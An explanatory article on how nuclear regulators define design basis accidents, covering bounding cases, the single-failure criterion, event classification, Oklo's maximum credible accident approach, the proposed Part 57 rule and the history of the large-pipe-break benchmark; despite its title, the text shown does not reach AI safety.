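# Design basis accidents: how regulators decide what a safety system must withstand, and what that means for AI safety standards

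## What is a design basis accident, and what is it for?

A design basis accident is a postulated accident that the designer of a nuclear plant must show the plant can withstand, under prescribed pessimistic assumptions and within set limits. "Postulated" means that analysts assume the accident happens without having to explain how it would come about. Every power reactor has a list of such accidents. Engineers calculate how the plant would respond to each one, and use the results to work out how much water the emergency pumps must deliver, how fast the valves must close and how much pressure the containment building must hold. Accidents worse than those on the list get lighter treatment, or none.

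In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets the rules. Under its glossary entry *Design-basis accident*, a plant must withstand such an accident without losing the systems, structures and components on which public health and safety depend.

### Why a shut-down reactor still needs cooling

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in a chain reaction, and in most plants water carries that heat away. Control rods, which absorb neutrons, can stop the chain reaction within seconds. They cannot stop the heat altogether, because the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and go on releasing energy as they decay. BYU's *Lecture 17 notes*, from Brigham Young University, give an approximate formula for this decay heat:

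P / P₀ = 0.066 × [ t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2) ]

Here P₀ is the power before shutdown, T the time the reactor had been running and t the time since it stopped, both in seconds. For a reactor that has run for a year at full power, the formula gives about 6.4% of full power one second after shutdown, 1.1% after an hour and 0.5% after a day. A large reactor makes about 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, so a day after shutdown it still makes about 14 megawatts, enough to boil away roughly 20 tonnes of water an hour.

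If the water runs out, the fuel overheats and radioactive material starts to escape. Three barriers are meant to contain it. The first is the fuel cladding, the metal tube around the uranium pellets. The second is the coolant boundary, which consists of the reactor vessel and the piping that hold the cooling water under pressure. The third is the containment, a strong, nearly leak-tight structure around both. Design basis analysis mostly involves showing which of these barriers hold, and how well, when something goes wrong.

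### From a broken power line to an accident envelope

Suppose a storm brings down the lines that connect a plant to the grid. The loss of offsite power is an *initiating event*, the first failure or disturbance from which an accident can develop. What happens next depends on equipment and people: the reactor shuts down, the emergency diesel generators start or fail to start, and an operator opens the right or wrong valve. An initiating event together with these later successes and failures is an *event sequence*. In one such sequence, the lines come down, one diesel generator fails, another starts, and the reactor is safely shut down and cooled.

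The NRC sorts initiating events by how often it expects them. An *anticipated operational occurrence* is one that it expects at least once in the life of a plant. The *Standard Review Plan* (2023), the manual that NRC staff use to review licence applications, includes loss of offsite power and a single operator error in this category. A *postulated accident* is one that nobody expects in the plant's lifetime, such as the sudden seizure of a coolant pump. The wider term *design basis event* covers both categories, wherever engineers use such events to decide what safety equipment must do. A storm that cuts the power lines is therefore a design basis event but not a design basis accident. A *beyond design basis event* is too rare, or involves too many failures at once, to be included in the design basis. One example is a station blackout, in which the backup diesel generators fail as well as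 the power lines.

Each event has too many variants to analyze them all. The *Standard Review Plan* therefore groups events by their effect on the plant, such as reducing heat removal or reducing the amount of coolant. Within each group, the analyst looks for a *bounding case*, chosen because a design that survives it should survive every other case in the group. If closing a valve raises the pressure, for example, the fastest-closing valve may well produce the highest peak, in which case slower valves do not need a full analysis. For a loss of coolant, the bounding case has long been a break in the largest pipe. Together, the bounding cases define the *accident envelope*, the range of conditions the plant must withstand. For a containment, the envelope includes the highest pressure and temperature that any of the cases produces inside it.

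Finding the bounding case takes judgment, because the worst case for one barrier may not be the worst for another. The NRC gives the example of a turbine trip, in which the turbine suddenly stops taking steam. The assumptions that produce the highest coolant pressure, which tests the piping, differ from those that leave the smallest margin against overheating, which tests the cladding, so the analyst has to run both cases. Reviewers often accept a simple argument that one event bounds another of the same type. They want much more justification for a claim that an event bounds an accident of a different type, because the interactions inside a plant are complex.

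### The four parts of the analysis

In a design basis analysis, the plant must meet a numerical limit using its safety-related equipment, given a postulated event, pessimistic starting conditions, and one further failure.

In a pressurised-water reactor, the reactor's own water passes its heat to a second loop of water in large heat exchangers called steam generators. One postulated event is that the pumps feeding the second loop stop while the reactor is at full power. An auxiliary feedwater system must then start automatically and keep the steam generators supplied with water so that they can remove the decay heat.

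The analyst starts from unfavourable conditions rather than typical ones. Power, temperature, pressure and flow each have a permitted operating band and a measurement error, and the analyst chooses starting values that push the result towards the limit. The applicant must also state the longest delay it expects before each protection system acts, and must allow for instruments that have drifted or been calibrated slightly wrong.

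The *single-failure criterion* requires safety functions to keep working when any one component fails in addition to the initiating event, and the analyst has to find the failure that does the most harm. This rule is the main reason nuclear plants have so much duplicate equipment. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, describes a sample auxiliary feedwater system in *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases* (2000). The system has two pumps with electric motors and one with a steam turbine, arranged in two separate and independent trains. It must remove enough heat after a single failure or with no alternating current at all.

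The limit depends on how often the NRC expects the event. Loss of feedwater is an anticipated occurrence, so the cladding must stay intact, and the event must not become an accident unless an independent fault also occurs. For a postulated accident, which is rarer, the NRC allows some fuel to fail, provided that the core keeps a shape that water can still cool and the calculated radiation dose stays within bounds. Risk combines frequency and severity, and the NRC wants every event on the list to carry about the same low risk, so it allows less harm from events it expects more often.

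Analysts credit only safety-related equipment in design basis analysis, so the strictest quality rules apply to it. When they calculate accident doses, they give no credit for an ordinary pump, even if it would very probably run in a real emergency. Newer reactors with passive safety systems can rely on natural forces such as gravity instead of powered pumps. Their designers must also show that the safety-related systems can reach and hold a stable state for at least 72 hours with no operator action and no power from outside those systems.

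### What the choice of accidents decides

Design basis accidents matter in practice mainly because they help determine which equipment counts as safety-related. Under eCFR's *§ 54.4 Scope*, part of the federal regulations on licence renewal, equipment is safety-related if the plant relies on it during and after design basis events for one of three functions: keeping the coolant boundary intact, shutting the reactor down and keeping it safely shut down, or preventing or limiting accidents that could expose people offsite to doses comparable to the regulatory reference values. Such equipment is subject to special quality assurance, must meet industry codes and, where accident conditions would reach it, must be shown to work in heat, steam and radiation. Adding or removing a design basis accident can therefore change whether a pump or cable belongs to this class, with a large effect on costs.

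The choice also determines what each item must be able to do. Section 50.2 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.2) defines *design bases* as the information that identifies the specific functions a structure, system or component must perform, and the specific values, or ranges of values, that the designer has chosen for "controlling parameters as reference bounds for design". The values may come from accepted engineering practice or from analysis of a postulated accident. In NEI's examples, the function of an emergency diesel generator is to start automatically and power the emergency equipment when offsite power fails. The values include a minimum voltage of 75% of nominal and a minimum frequency of 95% of nominal while the pumps start one after another.

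Design bases are narrower than design requirements, and the difference matters when someone finds a defect. A containment's design pressure is a design basis value because the safety analysis assumes the building will hold that pressure. A containment that cannot hold it is outside its design bases. The auxiliary feedwater pipes also have a design pressure, but the safety analysis assumes that system will remove heat. NEI concludes that a pipe that cannot hold its rated pressure puts the system outside its design bases only if the system can no longer deliver the water. The operator still has to evaluate and fix the defect.

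Finally, the licence depends on these analyses. The operator records them in a final safety analysis report, which the NRC reviews before allowing the plant to run. The report also helps determine which later changes need the NRC's approval. However, the NRC conceded in a draft guide, *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases*, that its staff had applied the definition of design bases inconsistently, and that inspections in the mid-1980s had found that some operators had not properly maintained their design basis information.

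Section 50.2 uses the term "design basis events" to specify which equipment is safety-related but does not define it, and applicants have instead taken the events from the *Standard Review Plan*. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, would add a definition and leave the existing definition of "design bases" unchanged. NRC chairman Ho Nieh aims to have the commissioners review a final version around the turn of the year, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

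### A test load and not a forecast

A design basis accident is a test case for a plant's safety features, though people often mistake it for a prediction of what is likely to happen or of the worst that could. The NRC explains this in the proposed rule, where it discusses how large a calculated dose the designers of a control room may allow for its operators. It writes that the assumed conditions are credible but "generally do not represent actual accident sequences". They are "conservative surrogates" that create bounding conditions for judging the safety features. Similarly, an engineer may test a bridge by loading it with a line of the heaviest lorries, without predicting that such traffic will occur.

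The dose calculation for people living near a plant shows how far the surrogate can be from an expected accident. The analyst assumes major core damage and a large release of radioactive material into the containment, which leaks at the highest rate its licence allows. The analyst also assumes that one of the systems that clean the containment air fails, that the weather disperses the plume poorly, and that a person stands at the edge of the site, on the centreline of the plume, for two hours without taking protective action. The calculated dose to that person must not exceed 25 rem, five times the annual limit for a US radiation worker. The NRC uses this figure as a reference value for comparing designs and sites, and does not regard it as an acceptable dose to the public in an emergency.

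The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania involved major core damage, yet the NRC estimates that the most exposed person received about 0.1 rem, or 1/250 of the reference value. This was only one accident, and the containment stayed intact, so the ratio illustrates the method's pessimism but doesn't measure it. The NRC repeats the comparison while arguing for a looser control room criterion (10 rem instead of 5, and in some cases as much as 25), but the Commission had already used the argument in 1996, when it revised its rules for siting reactors.

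Two of the required analyses show most clearly that a design basis accident is a surrogate. For emergency cooling, the designer must show that the core stays coolable after a pipe breaks, yet the dose analysis must assume that the core has suffered major damage. The two analyses would contradict each other as forecasts of a single accident, but they are compatible as tests because one examines the cooling system and the other examines the containment and the distance to the site boundary. The designer can't rely on the success of either barrier when testing the other.

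These pessimistic assumptions don't guarantee that a real accident will be milder than the one analyzed. The NRC adds in the same passage that rare events, such as those with multiple failures, can exceed what the designers originally envisaged. Analyzing a very severe version of one accident may also fail to reveal a weakness that a different accident would expose.

### Tools for what the list can miss

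*Probabilistic risk assessment* uses component failure rates to calculate how often accident sequences occur and how bad they are. A design basis analyst checks whether the plant can cope with an accident plus one extra failure, while a risk analyst considers any number of failures and estimates how often they would happen. Risk assessment can therefore reveal weaknesses that the fixed list of design basis accidents misses. Tison Campbell, a lawyer at K&L Gates, writes in *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) that it is largely complementary under the older US licensing rules but central to Part 53, the optional new route that the NRC affirmed in March 2026.

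*Defence in depth* means successive independent layers of protection, so that no single layer has to be perfect. The Part 53 definition in the eCFR calls for at least two independent and redundant layers and forbids relying exclusively on any one of them, "no matter how robust".

The hard part is making safeguards independent of each other. A *common-cause failure* occurs when one cause disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once. For example, a plant with two emergency diesel generators can satisfy the single-failure criterion and still lose both if they share a basement that floods.

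A *cliff-edge effect* is a large increase in damage caused by slightly exceeding a design limit. *Terms and Definitions*, from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), gives the example of a flood that overtops a barrier. The plant stays dry while the water is just below the top of the barrier, but a few more centimetres may put the equipment under water. An analysis that only considers floods up to the design level would not reveal this.

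## How is the list of accidents drawn up?

Early US regulators had no standard list of accidents. Edward Teller, the physicist who chaired the first federal committee on reactor safety from 1947 to 1949, recalled that the committee asked each reactor's planner to imagine the worst possible accident and then tried to think of a worse one. If it succeeded, it judged the planner's analysis inadequate. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, issued a list of example accidents in 1966 to standardize and speed up its reviews, and the NRC published the first *Standard Review Plan* in 1975. This history appears in the NRC's *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), a guide to identifying possible accidents for new designs.

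Chapter 15 of the *Standard Review Plan* is now the usual template for water-cooled reactors. An applicant searches for initiating events, groups them by their effect on the reactor, sorts each group by rough frequency, picks the limiting cases and checks them against acceptance limits. Applicants don't have to follow the plan, but they must identify where they depart from it and justify the alternative.

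### Grouping and sorting

A turbine that trips and a steam valve that closes by mistake have different causes, but both leave the reactor with too few ways to remove its heat. They threaten the same barriers and require much of the same equipment, so an analyst can compare them directly. The NRC sorts events like these into seven groups by their effect on the reactor. Westinghouse, the American reactor manufacturer, uses the same seven in its *AP1000 Design Control Document*, which describes a pressurised-water reactor with passive safety systems. The table gives examples from that document. "Reactivity" in the fourth row means the tendency of the chain reaction to grow.

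| Effect on the plant | A more frequent event | A limiting fault |
|---|---|---|
| Too much heat removal | Feedwater flow increases | Major break in a steam pipe |
| Too little heat removal | Turbine trips | Break in a feedwater pipe |
| Loss of coolant flow | Some coolant pumps stop | A coolant pump seizes |
| Error in reactivity or power distribution | A bank of control rods withdraws | Coolant pressure ejects a control rod |
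| Gain of coolant | Emergency cooling starts by mistake | None |
| Loss of coolant | A safety valve opens by mistake | Break in a large coolant pipe |
| Release from another system | The waste gas system leaks | Accident while handling fuel |

The NRC sorts these events into anticipated occurrences and postulated accidents. Westinghouse uses an older industry scheme with four conditions: normal operation, faults of moderate frequency, infrequent faults and limiting faults. Its definitions contain no numbers. An infrequent fault, for example, is one that "may occur infrequently during the life of the plant". The class can depend on the size of the break. Westinghouse treats a minor steam pipe failure or a small break in the coolant piping as an infrequent fault, and a major failure or large break as a limiting fault.

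Each class has its own acceptance limits. After a fault of moderate frequency, the AP1000 must be able to return to operation, and Westinghouse expects no fuel rods to fail. An infrequent fault may damage a small fraction of the fuel, and a limiting fault may damage more, as long as the offsite dose stays within the guideline values and the accident doesn't disable the systems needed to cope with it. The NRC's limits for pressure and dose follow the same pattern. Under the *Standard Review Plan*, the dose from an anticipated occurrence must stay within the radiation limits for normal operation, while the dose from a postulated accident may reach the 25 rem reference value or, for some accidents, only a set fraction of it.

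### A worked example: too much cooling

The AP1000's overcooling group has six entries. The feedwater can be too cold, or there can be too much of it. The turbine can draw too much steam. A relief or safety valve on a steam generator can open by mistake, or a steam pipe can break. The passive residual heat removal heat exchanger, which removes decay heat in an emergency, can start when it isn't needed.

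Extra cooling can be dangerous in a pressurised-water reactor because the water that cools the fuel also slows down neutrons, which helps them split more atoms. Colder water is denser and slows them better, so the chain reaction speeds up. If this happens at full power, the fuel may overheat before the control rods drop. If it happens after shutdown, it reduces the margin by which the rods hold the chain reaction down, and with enough cooling the reactor could start producing power again.

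A major steam pipe break is the bounding case because the other five events have tighter physical limits. The feedwater pumps can deliver only so much water, a valve can pass only as much steam as its opening allows, and the heat exchanger has a fixed size. A severed steam pipe is a much larger opening, so the pressure in the steam generator collapses and the water boils off quickly, drawing heat from the reactor's coolant faster than any of the other events would.

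The analyst then chooses pessimistic assumptions for each event. For overcooling, this means assuming that reactivity responds strongly to a fall in temperature, whereas an event that heats the water may call for a weak response. Westinghouse justifies these choices event by event, and concedes that some of the combinations may not be realistic. It also builds margin into inputs that many events share. For most accidents in which overheating of the cladding is not the limiting concern, it assumes that the reactor starts at 2% above rated power, although its measurements support an uncertainty of 1%. With the coolant pumps running, it assumes that the control rods take 2.47 seconds to fall about 85% of the way into the core, which it describes as a long time.

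However, the major break is a limiting fault, while all the other entries in the group except a minor pipe failure are faults of moderate frequency, which have stricter limits. Showing that a plant can survive the break with some damaged fuel doesn't prove that it can survive a stuck-open valve with none. The break bounds the whole group only if the analyst can show that it meets the stricter limits too. Otherwise the more frequent events need their own bounding case.

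### Why one bounding case is not enough

Analysts use different starting assumptions to test a turbine trip against different limits, and for a whole plant they may also need to study different events. A break in a large coolant pipe can uncover the fuel, so it is the obvious candidate for causing the highest fuel temperature. The highest containment pressure may come from a steam pipe break inside the building, which releases a great deal of energy even if the fuel stays under water.

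Different events can be limiting for radiation dose. If a tube in a steam generator ruptures, the leak is small and the fuel should stay covered. But the reactor's water enters the second loop, whose relief valves open to the outside air, so radioactive material can bypass the containment. A fuel handling accident may not involve the reactor at all. The limiting event for each quantity depends on the design. A single event can be limiting for more than one quantity, but an analyst can't assume this in advance.

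### The same events under a British licence

The French companies AREVA NP and EDF submitted their large pressurised-water reactor, the EPR, to British regulators for assessment. The companies' *Assumptions and Requirements for the PCC Accident Analyses* (2012) lists mostly familiar events but divides them into three bands by estimated frequency: "transients" (more than once in a hundred years), "incidents" (between once in a hundred and once in ten thousand years) and "accidents" (between once in ten thousand and once in a million years). The table compares the resulting list with the NRC's examples.

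| Event | NRC | UK EPR at power |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of offsite power | Anticipated occurrence | Transient if it lasts up to two hours, incident if longer |
| Steam generator tube rupture | Postulated accident | Incident for one tube, accident for two |
| Control rod ejection | Postulated accident | Accident |
| Complete break of the largest coolant pipe | Postulated accident | Outside all three bands |

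Moving an event from one band to another doesn't always change what the plant must achieve. The UK EPR has the same dose limits for incidents and accidents, so the limit for a single tube rupture is the same in either band.

The companies argue that the quality of the main coolant pipes rules out a sudden complete break, so they leave it out of the bands and consider it only when they check the design of the containment. They make the same argument about the main steam pipes, but they keep a steam pipe break on the list because it bounds failures of all the smaller pipes connected to them.

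The list also depends on the plant's condition. AREVA NP and EDF define six reactor states, from full power to a completely unloaded core, and analyze some events in more than one. A steam generator safety valve that opens when it shouldn't is classed as an incident at power but as an accident in an intermediate shutdown state, presumably because the plant spends less time in that state.

### Searching for what is missing

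The seven groups reflect experience with water-cooled reactors, so a designer who starts from them may overlook accidents that only other kinds of reactor can have. A molten salt reactor, for instance, may hold radioactive material in a salt processing system outside the core. The NRC hasn't written a standard review plan for reactors with other coolants, because demand seemed low and the designs vary widely.

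For new designs of any type, the NRC recommends "starting with a blank sheet of paper". It reasons that people who begin with an existing list tend to ask which entries apply to their plant, rather than which are missing. They may also carry over assumptions from older plants without noticing.

The search begins with a team of at least three people, whose expertise should range from reactor physics to plant operation. They identify every place that holds radioactive material, including spent fuel and waste, and the barriers around it. They then look for events that could threaten those barriers, and the NRC suggests that they combine techniques:

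- In a *failure modes and effects analysis*, the team takes each component or system, lists the ways it could fail and traces the consequences forward.
- In a *hazard and operability study*, which comes from the chemical industry, the team goes through the plant section by section and asks what would happen if a flow stopped, increased or reversed.
- With a *master logic diagram*, the team works backwards from an unwanted outcome, such as a release of radioactive material, to the failures that could produce it.

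The search must cover refuelling and other shutdown states, as well as events that affect several reactors on a site at once. The team then works out the event sequences that could follow each initiating event and must assign every sequence to a category. It may combine several initiating events or exaggerate their consequences to get a bounding case, a scenario worse than any single event in the group. The team checks its findings against operating experience and compares the finished list with those for similar plants. An independent reviewer also looks for omissions.

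None of these methods can prove that the list is complete. A failure analysis covers only the components and failure modes that the team thought of, and a logic diagram covers only the branches that someone drew. Operating experience is limited to what has already happened, and a new design has little of it. A review that finds no missing events is only modest evidence that the list is complete, especially if the reviewer and the team share the same training.

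Regulators have long known that the list may be incomplete. Clifford Beck of the Atomic Energy Commission's staff wrote in 1959 that it is "never entirely assured that all potential accidents have been examined", although he thought the search itself often made a plant safer. In 2019, the NRC's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned that people tend to believe new designs are perfect, particularly when the designers have eliminated the main failures of existing ones. The new design may have introduced other accidents that nobody has encountered yet.

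### One accident instead of a list

Another approach is to analyze a single accident that stands in for all the others. The American reactor developer Oklo took this approach in *Maximum Credible Accident Methodology* (2020), reviving a term from the early years of reactor siting. The paper supported Oklo's application for Aurora, a small metal-fuelled reactor that would use heat pipes (sealed tubes containing a fluid) to carry heat away from the core.

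Oklo starts with events that others have considered for past and proposed reactors, adds any specific to its own design, and removes those that can't apply. Its Aurora reactor has no water in the system, for example, so Oklo removes the break of a main steam pipe. An event counts as credible only if it is physically possible and could result from a single initiating event and the failures that follow from it. Aurora controls its chain reaction with rotating drums. By this test, Oklo excludes a drum that turns faster than its mechanism allows, and would also exclude any rotation that required two separate faults.

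For Aurora, the remaining events fell into four groups, which Oklo reduced to two bounding cases: a power surge and the loss of the system that removes heat from the reactor. The calculated dose was zero in both cases. Oklo chose the loss of heat removal as the maximum credible accident because the fuel became hotter and stayed hot for longer. The method also requires the analysis to assume one additional failure, usually in the shutdown system, and the resulting dose must stay below 25 rem.

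Oklo can replace the list with a single accident only because it has a single acceptance limit, the offsite dose, so it doesn't need separate bounding cases for coolant pressure or containment pressure. This makes the analysis much simpler, but the result depends more on the screening. An accident that needs two independent initiating events is excluded before anyone calculates its dose, however high that dose might be. Oklo also starts with events from earlier reactors, which the NRC's 2026 guide warns against, although Oklo does allow for new events.

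Oklo's second argument depended less on the screening. The company ran calculations that assumed a release from the fuel, and reported that none of the resulting doses came close to the limit because the reactor contained so little radioactive material. It therefore classified none of Aurora's functions or features as safety-related, though it still planned to apply the strictest quality rules to certain characteristics of the fuel.

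In January 2022, the NRC denied the application because Oklo had not supplied enough information on several topics, including the maximum credible accident and the safety classification of the plant's equipment. The NRC did not find that the reactor was unsafe, and Oklo could apply again. The two topics are closely connected because the case for having no safety-related equipment becomes much weaker if the chosen accident is not the worst credible one.

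### Part 57 and the 1 rem test

In May 2026, the NRC proposed to accept single-accident methods for a whole class of small reactors. *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) would add a new Part 57 to the NRC's regulations. A developer would have to show that nobody beyond the site boundary would receive more than 1 rem in a severe postulated accident, which is 1/25 of the usual reference value. The calculation would use much the same pessimistic assumptions as the usual dose analysis. The accident would have to be one that "bounds a broad range of design basis accidents", according to the proposed test as reprinted in Devanney's critical blog post, *Part 57*. Devanney objects that the test uses the total dose and ignores how quickly a person receives it.

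The developer could choose between two kinds of accident. A *maximum hypothetical accident* is a severe release that the analyst assumes regardless of its probability, as long as it is physically possible. It takes little analysis because nobody has to explain how the release would happen. Oklo's calculations with an assumed release from the fuel took a similar approach. A *maximum credible accident* leaves out physically unrealistic or excessively pessimistic assumptions, but the developer has to justify leaving them out.

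The NRC acknowledges that this choice could leave two identical reactors with different site boundaries and different sets of safety-related equipment. A developer who assumes the hypothetical release would probably need more land and more safety-related equipment, while one who argues for a credible accident would spend more on analysis. The NRC considers both outcomes acceptable because both reactors would meet the 1 rem limit.

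The proposal also limits the fuel in each reactor to 10 metric tons of uranium, plutonium and thorium. The large water-cooled reactors that the NRC examined hold roughly 70 to 150 metric tons, while all but one of the smaller and non-water-cooled designs hold less than 10. The limit is meant for very unlikely events that might release more than the analyzed accident. The NRC has addressed such events at large reactors with additional requirements, including rules on emergency cooling and severe accidents, while at small reactors the fuel limit would restrict the decay heat and the amount of material that could escape. This gives some protection even if the developer has analyzed the wrong accident. The NRC has asked for comments on whether a limit based on heating would work better.

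Part 57 does not appear to be final as of early October 2026. The executive order behind it sets a deadline of 23 November. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that the NRC called the data-reuse rule "the first major change to NRC reactor regulations" following the order, which suggests that Part 57 was still pending at the time.

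### Reopening an entry: control rod ejection

The NRC is also reconsidering control rod ejection, an accident that has long been on the list. In a pressurised-water reactor, the control rods enter through housings on top of the reactor vessel. If a housing breaks, coolant pressure can shoot the rod out of the core, and the power of the surrounding fuel rises sharply. The NRC, Westinghouse and the EPR's designers all place this accident in their most severe class of design basis events.

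General Design Criterion 28, one of the NRC's basic design rules for water-cooled reactors, requires designers to limit the damage from reactivity accidents. They must consider rod ejection, among other accidents, unless the design positively prevents it. The licensing rule that the NRC proposed in July 2026 would no longer require them to consider this specific accident.

The change alone would not remove rod ejection from a plant's safety analysis. An applicant whose control rods pass through pressurised housings would still have to search for initiating events, and would presumably have to explain why ejection is impossible, too rare to include, or no worse than another event. If the NRC accepted that explanation, the applicant would need a new limiting case for the reactivity group. This would likely be an accident in which the drive mechanism withdraws the control rods uncontrollably,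 which adds reactivity much more slowly. The plant would then no longer have to show that its fuel can withstand the fastest power surge now on the list.

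## Why did the largest pipe break become the benchmark?

The break of the largest coolant pipe has shaped water-cooled reactors more than most other design basis accidents. Regulators adopted it around 1960 to help decide how close to a town a reactor could be built. Later in the 1960s, after losing confidence that the containment could survive a meltdown, they began using the pipe break to size the emergency cooling pumps.

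### Distance as the first safeguard

The first large government reactors had no containment building, so the public's main protection was distance. By 1948, Teller's committee had a rule of thumb for the radius of the controlled zone around a reactor, which Mazuzan and Walker (1984), in *Controlling the Atom*, describe in words. As a formula it is:

R = 0.01 × √P

R is the radius in miles and P is the reactor's thermal power in kilowatts. The committee assumed that half of the fission products (the radioactive fragments of split atoms) would escape in a cloud, and that a person at the edge of the zone would receive 300 roentgens, an extremely severe dose. A reactor of 10 thermal megawatts needed a radius of one mile. A plant producing 1,000 megawatts of electricity would have needed a radius of about 17 miles and control of some 900 square miles of land.

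Utilities wanted their plants close to the cities they served, because transmission lines are expensive. Containment let them use less land. General Electric enclosed a submarine reactor at West Milton, New York, in a large steel structure, and nearly every American power reactor after that had a containment. In 1956, AEC commissioner Willard Libby told a senator that he expected power reactors to rely more on containment than on isolation.

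Nobody had worked out how much distance a given containment could replace, so the AEC judged each site separately. In 1958, the planners of a small reactor at Elk River, Minnesota, estimated that a person at the site boundary could receive 4,800 rem to the thyroid in the eight hours after a complete meltdown. The AEC's staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the successor to Teller's committee, agreed that accepting this dose might imply a dose limit that was much too high. They recommended the site anyway, with conditions on the containment and the purchase of more land.

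### A worst case that no practical site could pass

In 1957, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) published *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, better known by its report number, WASH-740. It estimated what a large radioactive release could do to the public. Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared the report for Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which was considering a law to limit and share the cost of accidents.

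Brookhaven's analysts assumed a reactor of 500 thermal megawatts, about a sixth as powerful as a large modern one. According to Nuclear Monitor (2007), an anti-nuclear periodical, they placed it 30 miles upwind of a major city. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes the worst case as a sudden loss of coolant combined with the failure of both the emergency cooling and the containment. The analysts estimated that this accident could kill up to 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage.

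The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* calls this a "maximum credible" accident, but Mazuzan and Walker classify it as a conceivable one, a much wider category. The difference mattered for licensing because only sites hundreds of miles from populated areas would have qualified if regulators had required protection against the worst conceivable accident by distance alone. Any site would have been acceptable if they had instead assumed that a plant had enough safeguards and that all of them worked.

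Nobody had a reliable estimate of the probability of such an accident, which might have resolved the problem. The AEC polled experts, who put the chance at around one in a million per reactor-year, but the AEC admitted that no one would ever know the exact figure. In 1964, Brookhaven began an update, which estimated far worse consequences because reactors had grown. The Portal gives the estimates as 45,000 deaths and $17 billion of damage.

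The AEC also hired the Planning Research Corporation to estimate the probability of a major accident from the little operating data available. Its analysts could conclude only that such an accident would happen at most once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two a year among 1,000 reactors. A second method gave a probability between one in a hundred million and one in ten quadrillion. The regulatory staff judged the estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

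### What "credible" meant

In 1959, the AEC proposed setting distances directly, with at least a quarter of a mile between a reactor and the site boundary, more for larger reactors, and 10 to 20 miles between the larger ones and big cities. It withdrew the proposal after some utility executives complained that the wording was too vague and others that any number would be hard to change later. But after the AEC's staff turned down a site at Jamestown, New York, city officials protested that the requirements had changed since they first discussed their plans, and the Joint Committee pressed for written criteria.

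In 1960, Clifford Beck's staff and the advisory committee therefore tried agreeing on an accident first and then calculating the distances from it. They called this the *maximum credible accident*, and it was a middle ground between the two extremes. They defined it as the accident resulting from the one equipment failure or operating error that would cause the most hazardous release. No other credible accident could have worse consequences.

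"Credible" here expressed engineers' judgment about which single failures they should take seriously, and had no numerical meaning. In 1958, a member of the advisory committee pointed out that the committee always assumed such an accident would occur but had never analyzed its probability. In 1960, both the committee and the staff still considered it highly unlikely.

For water-cooled reactors, regulators chose the complete rupture of a large coolant pipe. The escaping water would flash into steam, the fuel would melt, and part of the radioactive material would enter the containment. They assumed the containment would stay intact and leak 0.1% of its contents a day. This assumption accounts for much of the difference from WASH-740, in which the containment also failed.

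### A fixed release and fixed doses

The staff and the committee disagreed about how much radioactive material would reach the containment, so they negotiated a figure. They assumed a release of all the noble gases (such as xenon and krypton), half of the halogens (which include iodine) and 1% of the solids. Together these made up nearly 16% of the fission products in the core. Beck's draft then used this release to set three distances.

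| Distance from the reactor | Test in the 1960 draft |
|---|---|
| Exclusion distance | A person there receives no more than 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid in two hours |
| Evacuation distance | The same doses apply, but over the whole accident |
| Population-centre distance | The nearest town of more than 25,000 people is at least one and a third times as far away as the evacuation distance |

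The 25 rem figure came from the National Committee on Radiation Protection, which recommended it as a once-in-a-lifetime emergency dose for radiation workers. No such recommendation existed for the thyroid, and experts disagreed about what the thyroid limit should be, though many thought 300 rem was a safe upper limit. The third distance gave some protection in case the containment failed.

Beck and his staff acknowledged that their calculations were substantially artificial and arbitrary. They believed their pessimistic assumptions left more margin than a precise calculation would, but their main defence was that the AEC needed some defined basis for judging sites.

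The AEC adopted its siting rule, Part 100, in 1962 and kept the two dose limits. An accompanying technical report, TID-14844, gave a worked method that used the same release fractions. These fractions became the standard *source term*, the amount and kind of radioactive material that analysts assume an accident releases. An applicant who used it could start the calculation from the reactor's power and the fixed percentages, and no longer had to predict how much fuel would melt in a particular design or what would escape.

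### The case for a pipe

To analyse a loss-of-coolant accident, the analyst has to decide how large the opening in the pipe is. In a *double-ended guillotine break*, the pipe breaks apart instantly and water pours from both ends, so the opening has twice the pipe's cross-sectional area. For a pipe with an inside diameter of 75 centimetres, this is about 0.9 square metres.

Assuming the largest pipe breaks sets a definite upper limit on how fast a broken pipe can drain the reactor, because a break in any smaller pipe drains it more slowly. Real pipes may crack and leak for a long time before they break, but nobody could predict with confidence how a crack would grow. The analyst avoids that question by assuming an instant and complete break, and can then work out the size of the opening from the plant's drawings.

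The break is also a severe test of the containment. The water in a pressurised-water reactor is at roughly 300°C, and about a third of it turns to steam when it escapes into the building. The faster it escapes, the less time the walls and cooling systems have to absorb the heat. According to the NRC's *Risk-Informed Changes to Loss-of-Coolant Accident Technical Requirements* (2005), the earliest commercial containments were large and strong enough to hold the fluid from a double-ended break of the largest coolant pipe. In some designs, however, a steam pipe break produces a higher pressure in the containment.

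### Why regulators left out the reactor vessel

The largest possible break was in the reactor vessel, which holds the core and then had steel walls three to ten inches thick. A major rupture could empty the vessel and disable the safety systems. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) describes fears that the bolts or even the lid could fly through the containment. Yet in 1963, reactor experts considered a gross failure of the vessel not credible, and they designed no safeguards against it.

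Their confidence came from experience with boilers and other pressure vessels. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers had published its first code for these vessels in 1915, and their safety record over the next fifty years was good. In 1963, the society added a code for nuclear vessels, which covered materials, welding, stress analysis and inspection.

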